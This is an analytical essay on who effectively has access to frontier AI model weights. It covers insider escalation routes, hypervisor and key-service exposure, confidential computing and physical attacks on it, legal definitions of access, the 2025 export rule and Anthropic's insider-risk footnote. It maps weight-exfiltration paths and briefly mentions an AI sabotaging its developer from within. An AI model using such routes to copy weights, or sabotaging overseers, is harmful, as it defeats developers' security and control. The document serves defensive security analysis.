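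Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune's summary of the report (2026). The group guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's past practices. The group had used the model regularly since gaining access and could still use it when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems.

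The group used the model, but the reports give no indication that it modified the model or obtained any weights. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the members set it harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and that there was no sign of access beyond the contractor's environment. They would rightly be missing from a list of people with access to the weights. Restricting use to approved users should have kept them out, but failed because a credential worked for people to whom Anthropic had never given it.

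The group's entry resembles the locksmith case in the select agent guidance, where a key is useful only to someone who knows which door it opens. The contractor's credentials became useful once the group had guessed the model's address. The case also shows that a developer can cut people off only after it learns of their access. Anthropic could end the group's use by cancelling a credential, but it had to discover that use first.

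For the most dangerous abilities, developers may need to approve users one by one, much as the select agent program approves laboratory workers. Anthropic's September report describes biological research by state-linked users that its filters let through because the same work could lead to medicines or to weapons. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Such a program might approve thousands of scientists who will never have access to the weights, while as few people as possible should have access to the weight files. If one rule covered both groups, a developer would have to either vet every scientist as strictly as someone who could steal the model, or vet its own engineers no more carefully than its customers.

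## Infrastructure administrators: ability without opening a file

Even if a developer gives very few people permission to read its weights, many more may be able to get them because they run the machines, storage, keys and accounts. These infrastructure administrators are like the laboratory technician who has a freezer key but has never used it, except that several of them can also grant themselves new access.

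### What each administrator could reach

A developer might rent servers from a cloud provider and keep its weights as encrypted files in a storage service. Counting the steps each administrator would need to read the weights makes their positions comparable. A step is one action that the person's existing permissions allow, and reading the weights is the last step.

A machine administrator has full control of a server's operating system, so she can read the files and memory of any program running on it. If the server is running the model, she can read the weights in one step, because they are already decrypted in memory. Login records would show that she was on the machine, but she can often edit records kept there, so the developer has to send them elsewhere immediately. The developer can also avoid giving anyone a permanent login to these servers and let automated tools replace faulty servers.

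Cloud providers usually divide a physical server into several virtual machines, which are hosted by software called a hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that an ordinary hypervisor can read and change all of a virtual machine's memory. It can also pause the virtual machine, copy its state or move it to another server. A hypervisor administrator can therefore reach the weights in one step without logging in to the developer's virtual machine, so the developer's own records would show nothing. Keeping the model on separate AI chips doesn't prevent this. According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, the program that drives the AI chip runs on the server's main processor and handles the weights there unencrypted.

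A storage administrator is seldom on the list of people who may read the weights, but she can usually add herself to it and then read the files. The storage service should record her change to the list. If the developer encrypts the files itself and keeps the keys under separate control, she gets only an encrypted copy. RAND (2024) notes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, but this helps less with storage staff, who move terabytes between disks as part of their job.

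A key custodian manages the service that holds the master keys. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that anyone who can edit the service's access policy can authorise themselves and, if they can also get the encrypted file, decrypt the weights. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a developer's main administrator account at a cloud provider and can then find the encrypted weights, find the key that protects them and edit the policy. Giving different people control of the files and the keys removes this route. The paper also recommends logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights.

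An identity administrator manages user accounts and groups. She may have no permission on the files or the keys, but she can add herself to the groups that can read the files and use the key, and then read the weights. The separation between storage staff and key custodians therefore depends on her. To preserve it, the developer needs someone outside her control to approve changes to those two groups, and a record of the changes that she can't edit.

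A data-centre technician replaces disks, cables and servers. Her account cannot open any files, and no sequence of permissions gives her access to the weights. If she takes a disk or an unplugged server, she gets only encrypted files. A running server is harder to protect because it contains the decrypted weights. The main protections there are locked cages, cameras and escorts.

The cloud provider's staff fill most of these roles, though one person rarely holds them all. The *Security Model* from Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, describes the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in a server's main memory unless special hardware protection prevents it. The provider can also use administrative interfaces to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services, including their security policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a provider that also runs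 the key service "essentially has access" to the keys. The provider's hypervisor staff may be one step from the weights and its key service staff two steps, yet the developer probably doesn't know their names and relies on the provider to log what they do. A developer's access list is incomplete without the provider's, although critics and Anthropic staff have disagreed over whether such people count as insiders under Anthropic's security policy.

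### Effective access

Effective access is everything a person can reach with their current permissions, including anything they could give themselves access to. An account's settings show only part of it.

For example, suppose a small developer keeps its weights in one store, which decrypts files for any account on its permission list. The list has two entries, a group called "readers" and the service account of the release program. Eight people work near the store:

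| Person | Relevant permission | Shortest route to the weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, researcher | Member of the readers group | Reads the files | 1 |
| Ben, researcher | Member of the readers group | Reads the files | 1 |
| Carla, storage administrator | Can edit the store's permission list | Adds herself to the list, reads | 2 |
| David, identity administrator | Can edit the readers group | Adds himself to the group, reads | 2 |
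| Emma, machine administrator | Controls the server that runs the release program | Acts as the program's service account, reads | 2 |
| Farid, help desk | Can reset logins in the infrastructure department | Signs in as Carla, adds himself to the list, reads | 3 |
| Grace, storage manager | Can add people to the storage administrators | Adds herself, edits the list, reads | 3 |
| Hugo, network engineer | Can configure network switches | None | None |

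Two people can reach the weights in one step, five within two steps and seven within three. An auditor who read only the store's permission list and the readers group would find Ana and Ben.

To find the other five, the auditor lists everyone who can read the store, then everyone who can change who reads it or act as an account that can. She repeats the second step for each new name until no more appear. At a large company, this can take many more rounds and bring in people who have never heard of the store.

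The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, since Farid could finish his three in a few minutes, but it does affect how likely someone is to notice. Farid would leave a login reset and a new name on the permission list, and Carla might find that she could no longer sign in. Emma would leave much less evidence, because the store's log would show the release program reading weights, as it does at every release.

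The developer can shorten the list of seven by requiring a second person in the infrastructure department to approve any change to the store's permission list or to the two groups. Carla, David and Grace then can't act alone. Emma still can, because she doesn't change any permission. So can Farid, who could sign in as Carla to request a change and as David to approve it. The rule therefore reduces the list to four. If the developer also stops the help desk from resetting administrators' logins alone, Farid drops out too, leaving Ana, Ben and Emma. Ana and Ben may not need to stay on the list either. RAND found that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, so a developer could give researchers a narrower interface that does not let them copy it.

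### The ruling on IT staff

The Federal Select Agent Program has ruled that IT staff need approval if they have access, "direct or otherwise". That standard covers seven of the original eight people. Ana and Ben have direct access, and Carla, David, Emma, Farid and Grace have indirect access. Hugo also works in IT, but nothing he does gives him access to the weights. Vetting all IT staff would include Hugo, while vetting only people on the permission list would miss the five with indirect access.

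Carla, David and Grace resemble someone who can change a keypad code. The program exempts such a person if an alarm system protects the door. By analogy, the developer could exempt the three of them if every change to the store's permission list or the groups raised an alarm and someone could block the new account before it finished copying the weights. The response team might have only minutes to do this. The exemption would not work for Emma, because she changes nothing that would set off the alarm.

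Farid is more like the locksmith, who needs a check only if he can trace the key to the door. A help-desk worker who resets hundreds of logins might not know that Carla's gives access to the weights. That would be a weak reason to leave him out, because he could probably find her job title in the staff directory.

### Locking administrators out of a running server

Cloud providers usually restrict their staff through background checks, audits and separate networks. Asad and colleagues call these controls administrative because the hypervisor can still read a customer's memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. The processor also signs a statement of which software it loaded, and a key service can check this statement, a step called attestation,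 before releasing a key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could use these features to run a model on a cloud provider's servers:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in the provider's storage.
2. The server starts a sealed environment that contains a program for loading and running models.
3. The hardware measures that program and signs a statement identifying it.
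4. The key service compares the statement with the version the developer approved, and sends the key in a form that only the sealed environment can decrypt.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the environment and answers customers' requests.

An administrator of that server can switch it off but can't read the weights. If she substitutes her own program, the key service won't give that program the key. The same arrangement would block Emma if the release program ran in a sealed environment and received its credentials only there.

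The program inside the seal can read the weights, so the developer has to know that the program uses them only to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties audit its source code, build it separately and compare the results, to catch anything added during the build. The key service must also reject environments that allow debugging, and the developer has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program with known flaws. A person who can edit the list of approved programs has the same power as one who can edit the key policy, and neither loses any access when the developer adopts confidential computing.

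The number of such people depends on where the developer runs the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider's staff could get around the policy. Running the service on the developer's own machine prevents this, though the developer's key custodians could still get around the policy. The developer can also run the service inside a sealed environment, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models effectively require this arrangement. Such models may also need protection from the developer's own staff, starting during training.

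The paper covers only running finished models. Ordinary training leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's cluster and perhaps in its backups, where administrators still have access to them. The developer can destroy the unencrypted copies after encrypting the finished model, or it can train inside a sealed environment.

### Cloud servers without operator access

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a broader claim that applies to all customers of its Nitro servers. It says that no person or system can log in to these servers or read the memory of the virtual machines on them. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS admits that, as a result, its engineers cannot investigate rare faults on the machine where they occur and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware.

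AWS paid NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the claim. According to Redford's *Public Report* (2023), this was an architecture review, carried out in the last quarter of 2022, that focused on specific claims about Nitro's administrative interfaces. AWS reports that these included claims that no employee can log in to a server, reach customers' content through an administrative interface or put code directly onto a server. It also reports that the reviewers found no gaps in the design. In *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), the Spanish edition of the report, NCC Group warns that using its services does not guarantee a system's security. A sound design is good evidence that AWS has no ordinary route in, but weaker evidence about how AWS has built and run each server since, which customers cannot inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say that such restrictions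 are hard for outsiders to verify, though they cite the review as third-party verification of Nitro.

Nitro's restrictions apply to AWS's staff, so a developer that moved its weights there would still have to deal with its own staff, such as Carla, David and Emma. The claim about servers also doesn't cover who can use the keys, so a developer that relies on the provider's key service needs separate assurance about the people who run it.

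### People who can touch the machine

Confidential computing protects well against a technician who removes a disk or a switched-off server, but less well against one with access to a running server. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's designers treat a cloud company as hostile when it operates the hypervisor but trust the same company, as owner of the building, not to tamper with the hardware.

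In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors using physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They could also make unprotected machines pass the attestation checks, including NVIDIA's check for its AI chips. A key service that accepted such a result could release the key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update.

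*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage from such attacks, agrees that a full fix requires new hardware. It also notes that the attacks require physical access, so machines in well-guarded data centres are safer. An ordinary attestation, however, doesn't show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in one of its data centres. That would keep out a stranger running a server elsewhere, but the developer would still rely on the provider to supervise its technicians. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider's reputation gives it a strong reason not to attack its own customers. This is plausible for a company, but less reassuring about an individual technician who has a grudge.

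### What AI chips support now

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, supports confidential computing on products including the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, according to its *Supported Platforms*. On the H100 and H200, a developer can protect either a single chip or a whole server of eight, but NVIDIA leaves the links between chips unencrypted in the eight-chip mode to improve performance. The newer B200 can encrypt those links. NVIDIA describes its latest platform, Rubin, as the first to protect a whole rack and says the 72-chip version is in full production. The server's main processor also needs protection.

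The speed penalty need not be large. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. On up to eight B200 chips, the protection made running a model about 1 to 3 per cent slower and training 10 to 13 per cent slower, though badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test whether the protection holds. They also did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown might be greater when training on a cluster of thousands of chips. At 10 to 13 per cent, a three-month training run would take roughly ten days longer, which a developer racing a competitor may not accept.

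A developer can therefore prevent hypervisor and machine administrators from obtaining the weights from the servers that run its models, unless there are undiscovered flaws in the chips, their firmware or the approved software. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used firmware vulnerabilities to extract the secret behind attestation from an earlier generation of AMD processors. Anyone who can approve programs or change the key policy could still obtain the weights. Whether a technician alone with a running server could do so depends on her skill, her equipment and how closely someone watches her.

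### Does everyone have access at some price?

If a technician counts as having access because a device costing less than $1,000 might get her the weights, the definition would cover nearly everyone and no longer help a developer decide whom to vet. Many other people also have some ability to gain possession of the weights, with enough effort or expense. A cleaner could plant the device for her, an engineer at the chip maker could leave a flaw in the next processor, a criminal with enough money could bribe her, and the developer's chief executive could order her to make a copy.

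The same argument applies to pathogens, because any lock can be broken with enough effort. The select agent program vets people who can get in without breaking anything, rather than estimating how hard a theft would be for each person. The security plan covers break-ins and must provide adequate barriers. For Tier 1 agents, guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold until they do.

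For weights, using permissions the organisation has given is the equivalent of getting in without breaking anything. Carla, David, Emma, Farid and Grace could all reach the weights that way. An administrator of an ordinary hypervisor could too, because a hypervisor can read memory by design. The engineer at the chip maker would have to plant a flaw, and the criminal would need Ana's help, so neither belongs on the list. The chief executive also needs Ana's help, but the select agent rules would still require an FBI check for someone who controls a private laboratory.

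The technician resembles the unapproved cleaner, who can work near the agents only under escort or if the agents have extra protection. A developer could leave technicians off its list if they work under escort, or if the servers sit in locked cages with alarms that bring someone quickly. It would list technicians who can spend an hour alone with a running server that holds the weights.

This reply is less precise for computers than for buildings. A burglar leaves a broken window, but someone who exploits a software flaw may leave no trace, and it's unclear whether using a flaw that the developer has known about for months counts as breaking in. Such a flaw is probably more like a lock that the laboratory knows is broken, in which case everyone who can reach the door has access.

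Adequate barriers can also suddenly become inadequate. When a published method cuts the cost of defeating a processor's protection from $170,000 to under $1,000, a technician whom the developer had good reason to leave off its list may now belong on it. A developer that relies on confidential computing to exclude people therefore has to review the list whenever researchers defeat the hardware, even if its staff and their permissions haven't changed.

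## How other laws define access to information

Defence contractors, hospitals and exporters keep protected information on computers run by people who could read it, even if they never have. American regulators have long had to decide whether these people have access. Different agencies have answered differently, partly because they are protecting different things.

| Rules | What counts | Act or ability? | Knowledge or possession? | People or systems? |
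|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Possession, or "the ability to gain possession" | Ability | Possession | People |
| Classified information | "Ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" | Ability | Knowledge | People |
| Health records | "Ability or the means necessary" to read, change or send data, or to use the system | Ability | Neither, since using the system is enough | Either |
| Export controls | "Release" of technology, or sending it abroad | Act | Mainly knowledge for a release, possession for sending | Foreign people, and places |
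| Defence contractors | Systems that handle the data, could handle it, or protect those that do | Both | Possession | Systems |

### Classified information

US industrial security rules, which apply to companies that do classified work for the government, define access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Acronyms and Definitions*, as of June 2026). A cleaner who works alone beside a classified report has access even if he never reads it. Like the select agent definition, this one includes people who could get at the protected material or information, with or without permission.

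Under an older Defense Department definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a person may have access to information simply by being where the department keeps it, if the security measures there do not prevent him from learning it. A cleaner therefore does not have access to a report locked in a safe, much as a researcher in a shared laboratory does not have access to a Tier 1 agent in a locked freezer. The industrial rules also apply to contracts that require no secret knowledge, if physical measures cannot stop the contractor's staff from seeing or hearing secrets.

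These rules use separate terms for possession and permission. A custodian possesses classified information or has the job of safeguarding it. An authorised person is someone the government has found eligible, who has signed a non-disclosure agreement and who needs to know the information. A developer that lists only the people it has authorised to read its weights is therefore recording who has permission, which is not the same as access under the industrial security rules.

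### Health records

The federal security rule for electronic health records has the broadest of these definitions. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines access as "the ability or the means necessary to read, write, modify, or communicate data/information" or to "otherwise use any system resource". According to a compliance publisher's copy, J. J. Keller's *Definitions* (2026), this definition applies only to the security rule, and not to the neighbouring rules on privacy and on notifying patients of a breach.

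Because any one of these abilities is enough, a receptionist who can enter appointments but not read medical notes has access, and so does a technician who can only restart the server. This broad definition costs a hospital fairly little, because it mostly just has to manage a login and permissions for each person with access. The select agent rules require an FBI check instead, and a definition this broad would be much more expensive if everyone it covered needed vetting.

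### Export controls

Two departments run the main American export controls. The State Department covers arms, and the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Both treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. For these exports, BIS regulations current to August 2026 require a "release", defined as an inspection by a foreign person that "reveals" technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. A release therefore requires someone to learn something, but sending technology out of the country is an export even if nobody at the other end reads it.

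According to Export Law Blog, the State Department used to treat a foreign person's "ability to access" technical data as an export, whether or not the person ever looked at the data. The blog disagreed with this view and also criticised charges over a password that someone gave to a Russian national, because the charging documents did not allege that he had used it to see the technology. In the preamble to a September 2016 rule, the department wrote that "theoretical or potential access to technical data is not a release". *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, called this a notable change from a long-standing interpretation.

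The change may be less complete than the quotation suggests. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) revised the definition of release and defined a new term, access information, which includes decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Using such information to enable a foreign person to "access, view, or possess" unencrypted data is now a release. The word "possess" matters because a person can possess a file without reading it. An article in the National Law Review, a legal news publication, warns companies that giving a foreign person access to a network drive of defence data might be a release, even if the person never opens the data or doesn't know they have permission.

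The State Department has warned that giving a foreign person access information, such as a decryption key, without authorisation is a violation, according to the legal note *US State Department Opens the Door to Use Encryption Carve Out*. Commerce also requires authorisation, but only if the person handing over the information knows that an unauthorised release would result. The locksmith rule for select agents is stricter, because it treats a locksmith as having access even if he never makes a key for anyone.

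Both departments make an exception for encrypted data. Commerce does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if:

1. the technology stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient;
2. the encryption meets federal standards or is at least as effective;
3. nobody gives the means of decryption to a third party; and
4. nobody intentionally stores it in a country under an American arms embargo.

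Being able to access the data in that encrypted form is not a release either. The State Department's version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is nearly the same. A developer that relied on its cloud provider's key service would have trouble meeting the third condition, because it has arguably given a third party the means of decryption. A developer that kept its keys to itself would have a stronger case.

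### Defence contractors

The Defense Department requires many contractors to pass a cybersecurity assessment if they handle sensitive but unclassified information. Its programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, starts from the equipment. Before the assessment, the contractor has to sort its computers and other assets into categories set by the Code of Federal Regulations. The main ones are:

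- **Systems that handle the information:** they process, store or transmit it.
- **Systems that could:** they "can, but are not intended to" handle it, because the contractor's policies and procedures keep it off them.
- **Systems that provide security:** a login service is an example, even if no controlled information passes through it.
- **Systems out of scope:** they cannot handle the information and do not protect anything that does.

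At Level 2 of the programme, the assessor normally reviews only the contractor's documents about systems that could handle the information but aren't meant to, with a limited check if the documents raise questions. At Level 3, the highest level, these systems are grouped with those that do handle the information, and the assessor tests them against all the Level 3 requirements. The Defense Department therefore stops relying on what a system is meant to do once the information is sensitive enough. The same reasoning would favour counting potential access to a developer's most dangerous models, even if the developer counted only authorised access for its older ones.

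A contractor that wants to leave a system out of the assessment must be ready to justify why that system cannot handle the information. This is sensible because a list of permissions can miss indirect routes to the data. The assessment also covers outside service providers, even those that hold only security data such as passwords. That would include a company that resets a developer's logins.

All of this produces an inventory of machines, but not the names of the people who control them. A developer could start an access list from this inventory, but would still have to work out who has effective access to each machine.

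### Four people under four sets of rules

Take four people connected with the hypothetical one-terabyte model. One holds a complete encrypted copy but has no key. An engineer can change the release program without anyone's approval. A customer sends questions to the inference endpoint. A storage administrator can add herself to the list of people who may read the weights, which are unencrypted to anyone on that list. None of them has ever opened a weight file. If each set of rules covered model weights, it would classify them roughly as follows:

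| Rules | Holder of the encrypted copy | Pipeline engineer | Endpoint customer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | No access | Access | No access | Access |
| Health records | Arguably access | Access | Access | Access |
| Export controls, if the person is foreign | No release, if the encryption qualifies | No release until she obtains a copy | No release | Probably no release until she obtains a copy |
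| Defence contractors, looking at the person's equipment | In scope | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |

The health records definition includes the holder of the encrypted copy because she can still send the file to somebody else, which is a way to "communicate" data. It includes the endpoint customer because she uses a system resource. HHS wrote both this definition and the select agent rule, and in this definition "use" does cover people who never hold what they use. That works for hospital computers, where the department wants some control over every user. Applied to weights, the definition would count every customer as having access, as the literal reading of the select agent rule does.

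Export controls have the opposite defect. They apply only to acts, so they don't cover the engineer or the administrator until she takes a copy or somebody gives her one. That may be fair to an employee who has done nothing, but a security team has to decide whom to vet before anything happens. The deemed export rule also applies only to foreign people, so an American engineer who copies the weights to her own laptop in California has not exported anything.

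The defence contractor rules would cover the laptop that stores the encrypted file, because their scoping provisions contain no exception for encryption. They would probably not cover the endpoint customer's computer. The programme already excludes a remote-desktop machine if its settings allow only keyboard, video and mouse signals to pass, so that the controlled information stays on the server. The case for excluding the customer's computer is even stronger, because the customer never sees the weights, while a remote-desktop user can read the protected document on her screen.

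The definition for classified information leads to the same four answers as the select agent test. This makes the definition appealing, especially since governments and their contractors already know how to apply it.

### Why knowledge fits weights badly

The two definitions agree about these four people partly by coincidence. Nobody comes to know a model's weights in the ordinary sense. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take a person more than 31,000 years, and the reader would still understand nothing of the model's abilities. An engineer can take everything of value by copying the whole file to a portable drive, while learning almost nothing.

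The classified definition, which ties access to knowledge, suits documents better than model weights. It does cover material nobody memorises, since a person able to open a disc holding a million pages of secret reports has access without reading all of them. But each of those pages can teach a reader something, so being able to read even a small part of the disc matters. A visitor who glimpses a screen of weights learns a few hundred meaningless numbers. Under a knowledge test she has arguably had access to part of the secret, though she could not use it. A courier carrying an unencrypted drive of weights might have no idea how to read it, yet he could sell it to someone who does. The industrial security rules require the government to clear couriers, which helps, but for weights the central case is a person who, like the courier, can hand over a copy without understanding it.

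The need-to-know requirement also makes little sense for model weights, because no engineer at an AI company needs to know them. Some engineers need to run the weights, train them further or move them between data centres. The select agent law's "legitimate need" to handle or use an agent describes these jobs much better.

Training methods differ from model weights because a person can remember them and tell somebody else. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how companies could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned the best methods might therefore save years of work.

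Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast these methods with weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. Methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, which a limit on outbound traffic can't prevent. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence (spies who cultivate employees) as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Employees may also give a method away by accident at a conference.

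A possession test would fit such methods poorly. A researcher who leaves a company with a training method in her memory has no file to return, and cancelling her account does not remove what she knows. For methods, "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" is about right, and the RAND report recommends dividing knowledge into compartments so that fewer people know all of it. The report also allows for a company that protects its weights more strongly than its methods. Such a company would need two access lists, and many researchers would appear only on the list for methods.

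Secret weights and secret methods overlap in places. The RAND report notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. An encryption key is closer to a method than to the weights it protects, because somebody can read it aloud over the telephone. It therefore makes sense to ask who could learn a key, and the export rules on access information take roughly this approach.

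The US Department of Energy's *Access* lists several definitions, reflecting the department's responsibility for both nuclear weapons and nuclear secrets. For classified information, access is the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of it. For a nuclear explosive, it is being close enough to have an opportunity to steal, tamper with or damage the device "in spite of any controls". This is stricter than the select agent rules, under which an escort can keep a visitor from having access. For an information system, access includes being able to control the system's functions. Weights have something in common with all three, but the harm comes from a stolen copy, so the definition for explosives comes closer to fitting them than the definition for classified information.

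### The 2025 export rule on model weights

The United States has tried to control weights directly through export law. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that dealt mainly with advanced chips. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control did not apply to models whose weights the developer had published.

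The National Law Review reported that the control covered the parameters of a model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, counting those in any training after the first stage. BIS classed these weights as technology and gave them their own entry, 4E091, on its control list. A company needed a licence to export them to any country, send them on from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. A transfer here is a change of user or purpose, so a French company could have needed an American licence to pass its copy to another French company.

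Accounts differ on how BIS would decide licence applications. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm alert, reported a presumption of approval for a group of allied countries and companies headquartered there, and a presumption of denial everywhere else. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reported a presumption of denial for every application. Under either account, a developer could expect to be refused a licence for most of the world.

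BIS also extended the control to weights that had never been in the United States, if a company abroad had trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips that American rules controlled. A note in the regulation included fine-tuned and quantised versions, so a company could not escape the control by compressing the file.

Because BIS had classed weights as technology, showing them to a foreign employee could have been a deemed export. According to the National Law Review, the rule required no licence for deemed exports to certain companies' "permanent regular employees". Elsewhere in its regulations, BIS defines a permanent and regular employee as someone employed for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time and exclusively for the company under its direction. If the same definition applied here, a foreign researcher on the payroll would have been exempt, but a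 foreign administrator at a cloud provider with many customers would not.

That exemption makes sense for a rule about where weights go. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and developers could hardly have run their laboratories if each of them had needed a licence. But the exemption also meant that the rule could not have served as a definition of who has access. A foreign researcher who used the weights daily was exempt from licensing, while the select agent rules would require a check on anyone with similar access to a listed pathogen, American or not.

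The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). In May, BIS announced it was withdrawing the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the requirements, promised to formalise the withdrawal in the Federal Register, and said it would issue a replacement. The licensing requirement for weights therefore seems never to have had any practical effect.

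The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has promised not to enforce the licence requirement for model weights, but in August 2026 its regulations still contained at least the paragraph, with its reference to entry 4E091, that applies the control to weights produced abroad. A developer that sends such weights overseas without a licence is therefore relying on that promise. The general provisions on release, access information and encrypted data also remain, and they apply to whatever technology the rest of the control list covers.

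## How AI developers and AI laws define access to weights

The 2025 export rule on weights never had much practical effect, so in the United States developers mostly decide what counts as access to a leading model. Many of them refer to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo and colleagues. Its three recommendations on access are to keep every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, to reduce the number of people authorised to access them, and to harden the interfaces through which people use them, so that someone who can run a model can't also take its weights.

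RAND's interviews suggested that at some leading companies hundreds or even thousands of people could read the weights in full. By the calculation Nevo applied to 50 employees, an employer would need to be 99.9 per cent confident in each of 1,000 such people to have the same chance that all are trustworthy as it would with 98 per cent confidence in each of 50.

The advice about numbers concerns people authorised to read the weights, so it would not cover Carla, the storage administrator, who has no such authorisation but can add herself to the list of readers. RAND treats people like her as possible attackers. It grades security on five levels, according to the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds the routine operations of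 the most capable states, and level 5 adds those states' highest-priority operations. A developer that adopts one of these levels commits itself to stopping certain people without having to define access, but it can hardly identify insiders without deciding who has access.

### Anthropic's footnote of 14 May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The security half of ASL-3 also applies to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To meet the security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights by attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its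 own employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques without specifically targeting Anthropic.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to this list so that it covered fewer employees. The footnote defines "basic insider risk" as the risk from insiders who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" as the risk from insiders who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from the standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

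The labels "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they don't depend on skill. An expert hacker who works in marketing counts as a basic insider, while a newly hired researcher with an account on the training cluster counts as a sophisticated one.

Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights". The phrase could mean only the machines on which somebody can open a weight file, or every server that trains, tests or runs a model. Counting people who can request access makes the group larger. An engineer who could request an hour on the cluster, but never has, counts as a sophisticated insider. Under the select agent test, she has no access because a colleague would have to approve her request.

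In another respect, the footnote is narrower than the select agent test. An identity administrator like David can add himself to the group that can read the weights, but he might have no account on any machine that processes them. Anthropic would then class him as a basic insider and promise to stop him, although he could reach the weights in two steps.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision". It gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it was mainly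 concerned about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the next day that the company had quietly lowered its standard just before it had to meet it. He made several points:

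- **Size of the group:** Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had access to these systems. If the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.
- **Hacked employees:** Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its employees may not be protected against criminals either.
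- **Staff as a check:** Employees who understand security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the company doesn't aim to stop them, they have less basis for complaint.
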